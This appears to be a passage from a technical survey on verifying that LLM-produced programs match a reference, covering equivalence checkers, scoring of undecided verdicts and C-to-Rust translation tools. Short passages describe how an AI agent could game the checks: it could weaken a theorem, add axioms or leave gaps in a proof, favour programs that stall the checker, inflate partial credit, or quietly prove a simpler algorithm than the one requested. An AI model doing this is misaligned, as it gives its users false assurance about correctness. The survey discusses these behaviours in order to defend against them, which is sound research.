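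Their best-known example is `strlen`, which returns the length of a string. The obvious version checks one byte per pass until it finds the zero that ends the string. The version in the GNU C library, which Dutta (2022) reproduces in slides on the method, goes byte by byte only until the address is a multiple of eight. It then reads eight bytes at once and uses a few bit operations to test whether any of them might be zero. If so, it checks the bytes individually. One pass of the fast loop corresponds to eight of the slow one, except at the two ends of the string. Churchill and colleagues proved the library version correct, along with similar optimizations in 56 benchmark programs.

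Language-model agents can now write both the relation and the proof. A proof assistant reports which step failed, and the agent revises the invariant or the argument until the assistant accepts it. The agent can use invariants other than equations of a fixed form. Ye and colleagues describe rewrites that replace a slow recursive search with a table of stored results. The proof needs an invariant linking each table entry to what the original recursion would have computed. A fixed list of compiler-optimization patterns is unlikely to contain that invariant. An agent may still fail to prove a correct rewrite before its budget runs out.

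### Different loops and different data

Most of the difficult pairs above have different loop structures, but equivalence is even harder to prove when the programs do the work in a different order. In *loop tiling*, a compiler changes a program to work through a large grid one small square at a time instead of row by row, which makes better use of the processor's fast memory. After a hundred steps, the two programs have filled different cells. Dahiya and Bansal's relation matches the programs step by step, so it cannot be used to prove tiling correct. A proof has to describe which cells each program has already filled and show that the order does not affect the result.

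Two programs can differ as much in their data as in their loops. In the duplicate-finding example, the C program keeps its copy of the numbers in an array and tracks the length in a separate variable. The Rust program uses a `Vec`, a small record of a capacity, an address and a length, with the numbers stored elsewhere. The memory layouts never match, so the invariant can't require identical memory. Kim and colleagues instead relate each representation to a mathematical list, and the invariant is that both represent the same list.

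This also handles library calls. The C sorting function takes a pointer to the first element and another to just past the last, while the Rust one takes a pointer and a length. Both leave the list with the same elements in ascending order. The proof needs only that description, so it does not have to compare two sorting algorithms.

Databases raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose an old application keeps customers and their addresses in one table, and its replacement keeps them in two. A suitable invariant is that joining the two new tables gives the old one. *Verifying Equivalence of Database-Driven Applications* requires every matching pair of updates to preserve the invariant when run with equal arguments.

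### What a proof leaves to trust

A small part of a proof assistant, its *kernel*, checks every step of a proof, so an agent's mistake gets through only if the kernel has a bug. But the agent could also weaken the theorem, leave a gap with a command that tells the assistant to accept a step unproved, or add an *axiom*, a statement the assistant takes as true. A single false axiom can make everything provable. Kim and colleagues forbid their agent to weaken the final theorem and check that the finished proof contains no gaps or new axioms.

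The theorem also has to describe the real programs, and the kernel cannot check that. If someone models C's `unsigned` type as integers of any size, the proof about the sum from 1 to n is valid, but the compiled program still returns 32,768 for n = 65,536. Readers of Kim and colleagues' proof have to trust the formal description of LLVM IR, including its memory, and the parser that turns compiled files into Rocq definitions. Kim and colleagues also assume that their descriptions of 49 Rust library functions are accurate. They proved their descriptions of C library functions correct, but only against their own models of those functions.

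Because the proof concerns LLVM IR, anyone who relies on the final Rust executable must also trust Clang's translation of the C and LLVM's translation of the Rust program's IR into machine code.

Ye and colleagues avoid part of this because their proofs relate one Lean function to another, although speed measurements and real use still depend on Lean's compiler. The theorem does not cover the original C or Go program, and only testing connects that program to the Lean port. The theorem also excludes functions that read files or call code in other languages, because Lean does not define what those operations do.

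Automatic tools require more trust, because a reader must rely on the tool's code as well as on the solver. In *Peregrine*, Rhee, Gao and colleagues (2026) reduce the code that must be trusted for programs that process network packets. They wrote an equivalence checker in Rocq and proved it correct. A compiler can then use any method, including a language model, because the checker discards outputs that do not match. The programs have no unbounded loops, so the checker needs no invariants. It turns each pair of programs into a single formula and sends it to Z3, so the result still depends on Z3 being correct.

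## Timeouts and other undecided verdicts

A check is undecided when it ends with neither a proof nor a counterexample. No improvement in checkers can remove every such case, because no algorithm can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs. To see why, take any program P that needs no input and write two functions:

```python
def f(n): return 0
def g(n): return 1 if halts_within(P, n) else 0
```

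The helper `halts_within` runs P for at most n steps and returns whether it has stopped. If P never halts, g returns 0 for every n, just as f does. If P halts after 5,000 steps, g returns 1 for every n from 5,000 on, so the functions differ. So f and g are equivalent exactly when P never halts. An algorithm that decided equivalence for every pair of programs would also decide whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

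Both f and g always finish, so the difficulty remains even if every program is guaranteed to stop, because n has no upper limit. A checker that tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find a difference if there is one, but if the functions are equal it may search forever.

If n is limited to a million, the checker can run P for a million steps. Any check that bounds both inputs and running time can be decided this way, but the number of inputs doubles with each extra bit. Solvers usually avoid trying them all, though no known method always does. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) describes exact equivalence as coNP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also settle whether a given logical formula can be made true. This is because a program that evaluates the formula is equivalent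 to one that always returns false exactly when no assignment of values makes the formula true.

### What stops a checker in practice

Most undecided verdicts have more ordinary causes, and a different method may settle the same pair of programs in minutes. Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on the optimizer's changes to five C programs, including SQLite. Of about 24,400 changed functions, Alive2 gave a verdict on 5,448, ran out of time on 5,472 and ran out of memory on 462. Another 12,840 used a feature it did not support, most often function pointers or library functions for strings and input and output.

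Multiplication and division cause many of the timeouts. Liao and colleagues explain that turning these operations into circuits obscures the algebraic structure that would make the answer obvious. Longer functions also take more time to check, because Alive2 encodes each function as a whole.

Loops that process several elements at once are another cause. If one pass of the candidate handles eight elements, the formula needs eight copies of the reference's loop body to match it. The reads and writes in those copies may involve *aliasing*, where two pointers refer to the same memory. For example, if a loop sets `a[i] = b[i] + 1` and `b` points one element before `a`, each result depends on the previous one, and a version that reads eight elements together gives different answers. The solver has to consider this overlap unless something rules it out.

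### One set of verdicts, several pass rates

*LLM-Vectorizer* (Taneja, Laird and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4, a model now several generations old, to rewrite 149 loops from a compiler benchmark. The new loops use AVX2, processor instructions that can handle eight 32-bit integers at once, and each original loop is the reference. When the team ran both versions on random arrays, at least one of up to 100 attempts gave matching results for 125 loops. The team then checked these with Alive2 and put the undecided ones through two further stages that simplify the problem.

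The table totals the verdicts after each stage and scores them under three rules. The refuted column includes the 24 loops that failed the tests.

| Checks used | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Pass rate if undecided fails | If left out | If tests decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive2 alone | 26 | 41 | 82 | 17% | 39% | 72% |
| Plus unrolling in C | 54 | 59 | 36 | 36% | 48% | 60% |
| Plus splitting by element | 57 | 61 | 31 | 38% | 48% | 59% |

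The published figure of 38.2% counts the last 31 undecided candidates as failures. All 31 had passed the tests, and counting them as correct would give 59%. If Alive2's verdicts are right, the true share of correct loops lies between these two figures. Better checking narrowed the range from 17–72% to 38–59%. Pass rates alone aren't enough to compare two benchmarks that have different rules for undecided candidates or different time limits. Publishing the counts of proved, refuted and undecided candidates lets readers apply whichever rule they need.

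### What each rule favors

Counting undecided candidates as failures favors the people who depend on the code. It suits an owner who already has a reference, since the old program still works and rejecting a correct candidate loses only the improvement. But it penalizes candidates that are correct in an unusual way, and it makes the score depend on the computer and on the budget the grader allows. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write code with proofs and gives a model up to 20 turns with the verifier. Its mid-sized models wrote correct invariants but ran out of turns before finishing the proof.

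A failure also has to be attributed to the right cause. *SpecLoop* (2026) describes a system that writes a description of a circuit, has a model rebuild the circuit from the description, and checks the two circuits for equivalence. If the check is inconclusive, the system first retries the rebuild, and if the problem persists, it treats the description as faulty. Retrying is sensible, but a repeated inconclusive result doesn't establish that the description is wrong, because the circuit may simply be hard to check.

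Leaving undecided cases out of the score favors candidates that are hard to check. A model with ten proved programs, none refuted and ninety undecided would score 100%. The rule is fair only if the grader also reports the share of cases decided. Ravuri and Amarasinghe report a similar share for a related system, which returns a program only when enough of a model's attempts behave alike on generated inputs. On one benchmark, the error rate among returned answers fell from about 65% to 2%. A stricter threshold reduced the error rate to zero, but the system then answered only 15.6% of the prompts.

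Falling back on tests favors the candidate's author, and how much it costs everyone else depends on the faults. If a candidate differs from the reference on a share δ of inputs, m random tests all miss the difference with probability

(1 − δ)^m

as Ravuri and Amarasinghe note. With δ at 1%, 500 tests miss it less than 1% of the time. But the 64-bit sum in the previous section was wrong on one input in 4,294,967,296, and a million random tests would miss that fault 99.98% of the time.

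Taneja and colleagues' results show how weak this fallback can be. Alive2 settled 94 of the loops that had passed the tests and refuted 37 of those. In one, the original reads only some elements of an array, while GPT-4's version always reads all eight. The extra reads can cause undefined behavior that the original avoids, which the tests did not reveal. Accepting a loop if any of 100 attempts passes also makes it more likely that a wrong program gets through.

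Some graders replace the tests with a model's judgment. *Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes models trained on a formal tool's verdicts to predict the answer where the tool fails. The training cases are those the tool could handle, so they may be a poor guide to the rest. Ye and colleagues cite T-LLM, a system that combines the bounded checker CBMC with a model as judge and has a reported false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

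A person can review the undecided cases instead. This works best when the candidates are easy to read and the grader leaves few cases undecided, so it is manageable for 31 loops but not for 5,472 timeouts. If reviewers approved the same share of the 31 loops as Alive2 proved among the other 94, about 19 would pass and the overall pass rate would be 51%. The real rate may well be lower, because a loop that is hard to check may also be hard to get right.

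Partial credit favors candidates that come close. Half a point for each undecided loop would give LLM-Vectorizer 49%, but a program with half its behavior proved may still be wrong, so that score means little for deployment. Partial credit is more useful in training, because a pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from when every attempt at a hard task fails.

Ma and colleagues therefore score an attempt by the facts it proves. The verifier breaks each specification into *proof obligations*, such as a postcondition holding or an array index staying in bounds. On code-writing tasks, postconditions have weight 1 and safety checks have weight 0.5. An attempt that proves one of two postconditions and every safety check, with nothing else to prove, scores (1 × ½ + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. A complete proof adds a bonus of 2, so it always scores higher than a partial one.

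The untrained model produced verified code for 66.1% of new programs from DafnyBench, a benchmark of programs with written specifications. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised this to 71.0%, and training with partial credit to 93.5%. When the model only had to add a proof to correct code, the two rewards gave similar results, 75.2% and 76.7%. An equivalence checker could also give partial credit, for example for each output element it proves equal.

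### How training shifts the code

A model trained against a checker will produce more of whatever the scoring rule rewards. *LLM-VeriOpt* (2026) presents a small model trained this way, with Alive2's verdicts as part of its reward.

If undecided candidates count as failures, the safest course is to write code that the checker can handle. Benchmarks of verified code already show models doing this, even without training on the verdicts. *AlgoVeri* (2026) reports that models often prove a simpler algorithm than the one requested, such as Union-Find, which tracks which items belong to the same group, without the step that shortens its search paths. Having to supply a proof can also push agents toward simple implementations, according to Ye and colleagues, who cite *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write whole software repositories together with their proofs.

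Matching a reference doesn't prevent this drift. Union-Find without the shortening step is slower but gives the same answers, so it is still equivalent to the full version. The easiest candidate to prove equivalent is usually a near copy of the reference, which in translation means Rust that follows the C line by line. Some of the drift is welcome, because simple code is easier for people to maintain. The task's second requirement, such as speed or readability, has to counter the rest, and it needs enough weight in the reward to do so.

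If undecided cases are dropped or graded by tests, training instead rewards wrong programs that stall the checker over wrong programs that it refutes. Some wrong attempts will happen to contain a multiplication that is hard for the checker, and training will favor them. A grader can remove this incentive by never scoring an undecided candidate above a refuted one. Partial credit can be exploited too. Ma and colleagues count the obligations before the model starts, so that it can't raise its score by adding trivial facts and proving them.

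### Getting more verdicts

Raising the time limit is the easiest remedy, but it soon helps little. When Lopes and colleagues raised the limit from one minute to five, they got less than 5% more proofs and less than 17% more refutations. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, Alive2 proved only five of the 15 hard changes, even with two hours for each.

Splitting the problem helped LLM-Vectorizer much more. The original loop tests whether to stop before every element. If the number of elements is a multiple of eight, seven of every eight tests cannot end the loop, so Taneja and colleagues copied the loop body eight times in the C code and left those tests out. This settled 46 of the 82 undecided loops, 28 as correct and 18 as wrong. For loops in which each element depends only on elements at the same position, they then split the check into eight smaller ones, one per element. Only five of the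 remaining 36 loops qualified, but all five got a verdict.

The first of these steps narrows the input domain by ignoring arrays whose length is not a multiple of eight. Taneja and colleagues also assumed that arrays never overlap, and they checked only one pass of the new loop, which can miss a fault. One of their loops multiplies the elements of an array by 2, 4, 6 and so on. The AVX2 version starts with the even multipliers from 2 to 16 and adds 16 to each after every pass. If it added the wrong number, the first eight results would still be correct and the check would accept it, though the random tests would probably catch the mistake.

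Several solvers can work on the same formula at once, and the grader takes the first answer. Solvers search in different ways, so a formula that stalls Z3 may be easy for another solver. If two solvers gave opposite answers, that would reveal a bug in one of them.

A person can also supply a hint, such as a loop invariant or an intermediate fact, which the solver must prove before using. The solver may time out even when the hint is correct. *Quokka* (2025) describes a program built around the relation x = y(y + 1)/2, for which a language model suggested the simple, correct invariant that two variables are equal. The solver ran out of time trying to prove it.

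Agents can write the proof when the solver can't decide a claim. Trivet, a tool by Liao and colleagues, splits a refinement claim into cases according to where undefined behavior could occur and proves the routine ones itself. A language model proves the others, and Lean checks the result. Alive2 had proved five of 15 changes. Trivet proved all 15, with a median time of about eight minutes. It took under six minutes to prove that (x / y) · y ≤ x for 32-bit numbers, which Alive2 had not settled in two hours. On 15 easier changes, Alive2 needed less than a second each and Trivet again about eight minutes, so it makes sense to run the solver first and use the agent only for what remains. Trivet handles only integer code without memory operations, and only one simple form of loop.

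Agents still fail to finish many proofs about ordinary software. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that its system solved 669 of 672 problems from a university mathematics competition. On a code verification benchmark, the same system proved 66.7% of the easy problems and 37.6% of the hard ones.

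## Translating C to Rust with language models

C lets a program write past the end of an array or use memory it has already released, and attackers exploit such errors. Safe Rust prevents these errors through compiler-enforced rules and runtime checks. *Beyond Source Code* (Tadesse, d'Amorim et al., 2026) cites reports from Microsoft and Google that about 70% of their critical security bugs come from memory-unsafe languages. DARPA, the US defense research agency, therefore funds TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust).

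Translating C to Rust is also a natural test case for grading against a reference, because every job starts with a working program. Rule-based translators such as C2Rust already convert C automatically, but most of their output sits in `unsafe` blocks, where Rust relaxes the safety rules that make translation worthwhile. Language models write safer and more readable Rust, but they make mistakes, so their translations must be checked against the C program.

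Tadesse and colleagues also tested whether a model needs the C code as its description of the task. They had GPT-5.2 translate 300 short C programs in three ways:

| What the model translated from | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| The C code | 98.6% |
| An English specification, repaired with the help of tests | 95.3% |
| Both | 98.3% |

A model had written each specification from the C code. Without the repair step, the pass rate was about 86%, so the English descriptions had left out some of the code's behavior. The 95.3% is probably too high, because the same tests guided the repairs and scored the translations. But the Rust written from specifications alone had about a sixth as many `unsafe` blocks and fewer than half as many style warnings, because a model that sees the C tends to copy its structure as well as its behavior.

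### The shared loop

Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, describe a simple version of the loop that most of these systems use. The system asks a model to translate C code into Rust without changing any names. The Rust compiler and Clippy, Rust's standard style checker, check the result, and the model uses their error messages to try again. Once the code passes, a fuzzer calls the C and Rust functions on the same inputs. Any difference goes back to the model as a counterexample. If the fuzzer finds no difference within the time limit, the system accepts the translation.

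The team ran this loop on 50 C files, 30 of them from internal automotive software. One round of feedback improved the success rate by up to 24%, and combining several rounds with several fresh attempts improved it by up to 50%. The models were small or old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Feedback also narrowed the gap between models, which suggests that the checker matters as much as the choice of model.

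### Passing one input to two languages

A fuzzer has to give both functions the same value, but C and Rust store most values differently. Eniser, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs*, solve this with JSON, a text format that most languages can read and write. Their tool, Fluorine, which also accepts programs in Go, tests a translation in four steps:

1. The fuzzer generates a value for the Rust function's arguments, such as a record containing a list and a counter.
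2. Fluorine writes the value as JSON, and the original program reads it into its own record by matching the field names.
3. Both functions run.
4. Fluorine sends the original's results back as JSON and compares them with the Rust results, including any changes to the arguments.

With M for the conversion from the original's data to Rust's and M′ for the conversion back, the claim under test is

∀s, f(s) = M′(f′(M(s)))

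The fuzzer tests only a sample of the values of s. Fluorine accepts a translation if the fuzzer finds no difference in five minutes, and in that time the fuzzer reached 97% of the lines of code on average. Reaching a line is weak evidence that it is correct, since a line can be wrong for only one value.

The conversions also limit what Fluorine can check. Eniser and colleagues tried five models on 408 pieces of code from seven open-source projects, and the best, GPT-4o, succeeded on 47.3%. Of all the failures, 52.6% occurred because Fluorine could not convert the translation's data types, 40.3% because the fuzzer found a difference, and 7.0% because the Rust never compiled. Fluorine could not tell whether the translations in the first group were correct, so the true success rates were probably higher than the reported ones.

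Success dropped sharply for code longer than about 100 lines. Eniser and colleagues offer a simple model of this. If a language model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) wrong with probability e, it writes n tokens without a mistake with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At one error per 1,000 tokens, the probability is 61% for 500 tokens and under 1% for 5,000. Newer models make fewer errors, but by this reasoning it is still better to translate and check a program in small pieces.

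### A machine-made Rust copy of the C

*VERT* (Yang, Takashima et al., 2024) avoids most of the conversion problem by comparing two Rust programs. Its reference is a Rust copy of the C program, made by compiling the C to WebAssembly and translating the result to Rust with rWasm. This copy should behave as the C does because every step follows fixed rules, but it reads like assembly code and would be hard to maintain.

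VERT must then find where the input enters the unreadable copy. Suppose the C function reverses the digits of a number. The user supplies a small function that calls it on 123 and checks that the answer is 321. VERT makes the copy, changes 123 to 456 and 321 to 654 in the C, and makes a second copy from the changed C. The two copies differ only where those constants appear, so VERT can locate the input and the expected answer and replace both with variables. To test the candidate on any number x, VERT runs the candidate on x, puts x and the candidate's answer into the copy, and uses the copy's own comparison to check whether that answer matches the copy's.

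VERT then runs three checks, each with a limit of 120 seconds. The first runs both programs on random inputs. The other two, *bounded* and *full*, use Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust. The full check also proves that no run goes past the loop bound. Even the full check does not cover every input, because VERT tries arrays only up to the length in the user's sample call.

Yang and colleagues translated 520 C programs with Claude 2, a model from 2023. These are the numbers that passed each stage:

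| What the model got | Compiled | Random tests | Bounded check | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 239 | 49 | 6 | 0 |
| Up to 20 attempts, with repair of compiler errors | 339 | 195 | 29 | 4 |
| The same, plus counterexamples | 339 | 209 | 193 | 15 |

In VERT's experiment, showing the model its counterexamples made the largest difference to results on the bounded check. But Eniser and colleagues found that starting from scratch worked better than showing the model its mistake. Their counterexamples were large data structures full of random values, which people could not make sense of either. VERT's programs mostly take a few numbers or a short array, so their counterexamples are probably easier to learn from. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

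Loops explain why so few programs passed the full check. Of the programs that Kani could not verify, 86% loop explicitly over their input. For five functions that had timed out, Yang and colleagues also tried Verus, a verifier that relies on a person to supply the loop invariants. They proved three equivalent, but a 15-line function that reads an integer needed 92 lines of specification and proof.

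### Comparing formulas instead of results

*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) compiles the C program and its Rust translation to LLVM IR and runs each function on symbolic inputs with KLEE, a symbolic execution engine. For every path through a function, KLEE produces a formula for the result in terms of the input. RustAssure represents each formula as a graph and counts the changes needed to turn the C graph into the Rust one. A count of zero means that the formulas are the same.

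One fault it found was in a function that decodes UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. The function returns the number of bytes in the next character and stores the character in an output variable. If the bytes are invalid, it should return −1 and store the first byte unchanged. Given the bytes C2 and 41 (in hexadecimal), the function keeps the low five bits of C2, which are 02, and then detects that 41 cannot follow C2. The C version restores C2 before storing the result, but the Rust translation omitted that line and stored 02.

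The library's tests missed the fault because they check only for the −1. To reach it, a fuzzer has to produce a valid first byte and an invalid second one. Symbolic execution exposes the fault as soon as KLEE follows that path, because the C formula is "the first byte" and the Rust formula is "the low five bits of the first byte".

Comparing the shapes of formulas can report a difference between formulas that always have the same value. For example, x(y + 1) and xy + x give different graphs. Bai and Palit chose this comparison over a solver to keep the tool simple, and they first remove some known differences, such as the type conversions that Rust adds for its overflow checks. A person therefore has to check each reported difference. On the two libraries for which they give figures, between 86% and 88% of the functions that RustAssure flagged were wrong, and it flagged every wrong one.

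RustAssure also replaces each call to another function with a symbol for its result, so a developer can check a function even if the functions it calls don't compile yet. This is useful because GPT-4o's translations compiled for only 158 of the 176 C functions in the study.

### One list in two memory layouts

Fluorine converts data between C and Rust while the programs run. In R2C2, Kim and colleagues instead relate the C data to the Rust data in a refinement proof, which an AI agent writes in Rocq. The proof links the two data layouts through a *common abstraction*, a mathematical value that both represent.

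Take the list [3, 1, 2] of 32-bit integers. The addresses here are made up:

| | C array | Rust `Vec` |
|---|---|---|
| What the function holds | Address 1000 and length 3 | A record with capacity 4, address 8000 and length 3 |
| Where the numbers are | 3 at 1000, 1 at 1004, 2 at 1008 | 3 at 8000, 1 at 8004, 2 at 8008 |

R2C2 defines how each layout represents a list. An array at address p with length n represents a list L if L has n elements and element i, counting from 0, is at address p + 4i. A `Vec` represents L if its record holds the length of L, the address of an array that represents L, and any capacity. Under the common abstraction, the C array and the Rust `Vec` represent the same list, except that where the C list contains poison, the Rust list may contain any value.

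Each definition also includes permissions for the memory cells it mentions, and two objects can never both have permission to write to the same cell. If a function copies its input and sorts the copy, these permissions directly imply that the input is unchanged. Without them, the proof would have to show separately that every write missed the original.

R2C2 describes the C and Rust sort functions by their effect on the list, so the proof replaces [3, 1, 2] with [1, 2, 3] on both sides, and both sides still represent the same list. When the functions return, the proof compares their results as lists, ignoring addresses and capacities. R2C2 treats strings, tables, files and simple records the same way.

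### The chain of proofs

Refinement carries over: if X refines Y and Y refines Z, then X refines Z. Kim and colleagues use this to divide the proof into four steps:

1. The Rust program refines a version of itself with the code of every library function pasted in at each call.
2. That version refines the C program, also with its library code pasted in and with added annotations.
3. The annotated C with pasted code refines the annotated C that calls the library normally.
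4. The annotated C refines the original C program.

The library code must be pasted in because corresponding C and Rust functions, such as the two sort functions, take different arguments, so the proof cannot match one call with the other. The annotations record which rights over memory pass between caller and callee at each call and return. They exist only for the proof, and the last step removes them.

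Only step 2, the comparison of Rust with C, depends on the particular pair of programs. Kim and colleagues proved the other three steps once for all programs, so the agent doesn't have to. They also gave the agent rules for common moves, such as running one program ahead of the other or relating two loops.

If the agent concludes that the claim is false, it must propose an input on which the programs differ, and R2C2 runs both programs on that input before reporting a counterexample. A mistaken agent therefore cannot produce a false proof or invent a difference.

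A model does influence the theorem at one point. Before the proof starts, another model matches the C arguments to the Rust arguments, and R2C2 builds the theorem from that matching. Suppose the C function returns a − b and the Rust version, with its parameters in the same order, returns b − a. If the model matched C's a to Rust's b and C's b to Rust's a, the proof would succeed, but a caller that passed the arguments in the original order would get the wrong sign. Checking the matching takes a few seconds and is worth doing for every function.

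### Three checkers on 519 translations

Kim and colleagues took 519 C programs from VERT's benchmark, had GPT-6 Sol translate them into Rust, and ran all three checkers on the results. Most of the programs are short algorithms on numbers, strings and arrays, and 15 are parts of real projects. The programs average 13.3 lines, and the longest is 154.

| Checker | Accepted | Reported a difference | No result |
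|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 (3 genuine) | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

When R2C2 accepts a translation, it also gives a stronger guarantee than VERT or RustAssure, because the guarantee covers runs of any length. In this comparison, VERT unrolled each loop at most 14 times, and RustAssure used arrays of 100 elements and spent up to three hours on each function.

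Most of the reported differences were false alarms. VERT raised 120 of them on translations that R2C2 proved correct. Of these, 23 came from changes VERT made while preparing the code, such as replacing 64-bit floating-point numbers with 32-bit ones. The rest came from the invalid inputs and strict equality requirement described earlier. R2C2 also proved 68 of the 74 translations in which RustAssure reported a difference to be correct. RustAssure had sometimes matched the wrong arguments or compared unfinished formulas after a timeout. R2C2's own 23 false alarms came from C code whose undefined behavior disappeared during compilation.

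These figures show how often each tool can confirm a correct translation, but they give little evidence of how often it catches a wrong one. Only three of the 519 translations are known to be wrong, so a grader that accepted everything would have made only three known mistakes. VERT and RustAssure accepted none of the three, but they gave no valid counterexample for any of them.

The benchmark also favors R2C2. Kim and colleagues chose its common abstractions by looking at these programs, and it has descriptions only of the library functions that the programs use, 25 from C and 49 from Rust. If a new program calls any other library function, someone must first write a description of it. The researchers also set the limits on each program's inputs by hand. Four of the seven failures involved records that contain pointers to records of the same kind, as linked lists and trees do. Such structures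 are rare in this benchmark but very common in real C code.

Two of the three genuine errors are the failed memory allocations described earlier. The other is the truncated string length. In simplified form, the C code is

```c
int len = strlen(text);
int digits[len + 1];
for (int k = 0; k < len; k++) digits[k + 1] = text[k] - '0';
```

and the Rust code is

```rust
let len = text.len() as i32;
let mut digits = vec![0; (len + 1) as usize];
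for (k, ch) in text.chars().enumerate() { digits[k + 1] = ch as i32 - '0' as i32; }
```

For a string of 2³² + 3 characters, `len` is 3 in both programs, so both create an array with positions 0 to 3. The Rust loop does not stop at `len`, so it panics at the fourth character when it tries to write to position 4. The two loops behave the same way on ordinary strings. A fuzzer is unlikely to try a four-gigabyte string, and neither VERT nor RustAssure covers arrays of that size. The agent found the difference because the proof must show that `len` equals the length of the string, which is false for this one.

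### What a proof costs

R2C2 took 23.3 minutes and $2.91 per translation on average, excluding the seven failures. The medians were lower, at 13.0 minutes and $1.09, because a few hard programs raised the averages. The most expensive program, which has three nested loops, took more than five and a half hours and cost $44.31. Counterexamples cost $0.31 on average, compared with $3.05 for proofs.

At the average price, translating 100,000 lines of C would cost about $22,000 if the code came in pieces as short and simple as those in this study. That is much less than the cost of a manual rewrite, but real code can seldom be divided into such pieces, and longer code took more time and money to translate.

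The choice of model changes the price a great deal. Kim and colleagues ran four models on 21 of the programs, seven at each level of difficulty. These are the average costs per program:

| Model | Proved | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 20 | $0.65 | $12.67 | $40.77 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21 | $0.57 | $5.73 | $27.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | $3.86 | $27.80 | $155.65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | $2.87 | $27.64 | $60.78 |

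Terra has the lowest price per token, but its proofs cost more than Sol's at every level. The two most expensive models saved time only on the hard programs, where Opus took 137 minutes on average and Sol took 193.

### From functions to whole programs

The largest program that Kim and colleagues tried is the 312-line reference implementation of QOI, a simple image format. R2C2 proved the translations of its two public functions, which read and write image files. The proofs took 12.6 and 7.0 hours. The program is about 23 times as long as the benchmark's average program, and the two proofs together took about 50 times as long as the average check.

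Both functions use files, which the proof cannot treat as ordinary memory. R2C2 records each opening, reading and closing of a file as an event, and the Rust program must produce the same events as the C. This is stricter than most owners would want, because a translation that reads a file in one call would fail if the C reads it in several, even if both get the same bytes. Kim and colleagues present the study as a demonstration and do not claim full support for input and output. R2C2's model also leaves out C's internal buffering.

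Translating a whole project requires separately translated functions to fit together. If a model translates two functions in separate requests, it may produce two different Rust versions of the same C record, and the parts will not link. RustAssure therefore translates all the record types first and gives the model the stored translations along with each function that uses them.

Data types from outside libraries are harder, because code outside a library often cannot access their internals. *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for Go projects. For each such type, a model defines a neutral data format and writes *adapters*, functions that convert values to and from that format using only what the libraries make public. For example, to pass an encryption key from Go to Rust, the adapters save it in a standard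 byte format with the Go library and rebuild it with the Rust one. The system checks that a value sent to Rust and back returns unchanged, then runs both versions of each function on the inputs from the project's unit tests.

On six Go projects, an average of 95.83% of the translations compiled, and the same share matched the original. The round-trip check can miss errors that cancel out. If the adapters swap two fields when passing a value to Rust and swap them back when returning it, the value comes back intact, but the Rust function has received the wrong input. The comparison also uses only the unit tests' inputs, so the evidence is limited to those inputs. C projects need similar adapters whenever a library gives its caller a pointer to data the caller cannot inspect.

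For TRACTOR, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests each translated program as a whole against the C original and keeps some of the tests hidden from the translators. Both programs read and write text and files in the same form, so the testers don't have to match a C array with a Rust `Vec`. But a whole-program test may never reach an unusual case inside one function. Hassnain found number-parsing faults in ACTOR's translations, which had passed these hidden tests.

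## Differential testing, and testing the checker itself

Proofs and solvers cover only some of the programs people want to replace. For the rest, a grader can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results, as McKeeman's team did with compilers. Most C-to-Rust translators check their translations this way. A wrong program can pass if the inputs don't trigger the bug or the check doesn't compare the part of the output that differs, so the check itself needs testing.

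### From two builds to a list of defects

The grader starts by building both programs with the settings their users rely on. Runtime Verification, a company that rewrote C kernel code in Rust, found a mismatch that came partly from its own build. The C code computes a buffer size as bits per pixel times width times height, divided by 8, in 32-bit signed arithmetic. For an image of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels at 32 bits each, the product is 2³¹, one more than the largest value a 32-bit signed integer can hold. The kernel's developers compile with `-fno-strict-overflow`, which makes the product wrap to −2³¹. The company's test build lacked that flag, so the compiler optimized the calculation differently. The mismatch still revealed a real defect, because a buffer size should never wrap.

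Similarly, a Rust debug build panics on integer overflow by default, while a release build wraps. Hassnain therefore built each translation in the profile its own system uses, then reran 88 cases that had crashed or returned wrong integers in the other profile. All but two still differed from the C.

Random values rarely hit the edges of the input domain, so Hassnain's scripts also choose inputs to suit the kind of code being tested. They give integer arguments both ends of their range, the powers of two and their neighbors, and some values in between. They run command-line programs with each option alone and with pairs of options, on empty, binary and very large files, on a missing file and on a directory. They test libraries with fixed sequences of calls. Ye and colleagues add inputs on which several independently written candidates disagree, since at least one candidate must be wrong on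 those inputs.

The grader discards inputs on which the reference has undefined behavior, for instance by the sanitizer rule described earlier, and compares all observable behavior on the rest. A single difference is enough to reject a candidate. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026), which also translates C to Rust, counts a case as a full success only if the Rust matches the C on every test input. It separately reports the average share of tests passed.

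A failing input may contain a lot of irrelevant detail. *Shrinking* removes pieces of it while the two programs still differ. In C2SaferRust's version of `tail`, which prints the end of a file, the option `-c 3` should print the last three bytes but prints the last three lines. Suppose a test exposes this with four options and a thousand-line file. Shrinking could reduce it to `tail -c 1` on a file that contains only `ab`, where the C prints `b` and the Rust prints `ab`. The cause is then easy to find. The Rust stores the choice between bytes and lines in a new local variable, but the code that prints the output reads the old global one.

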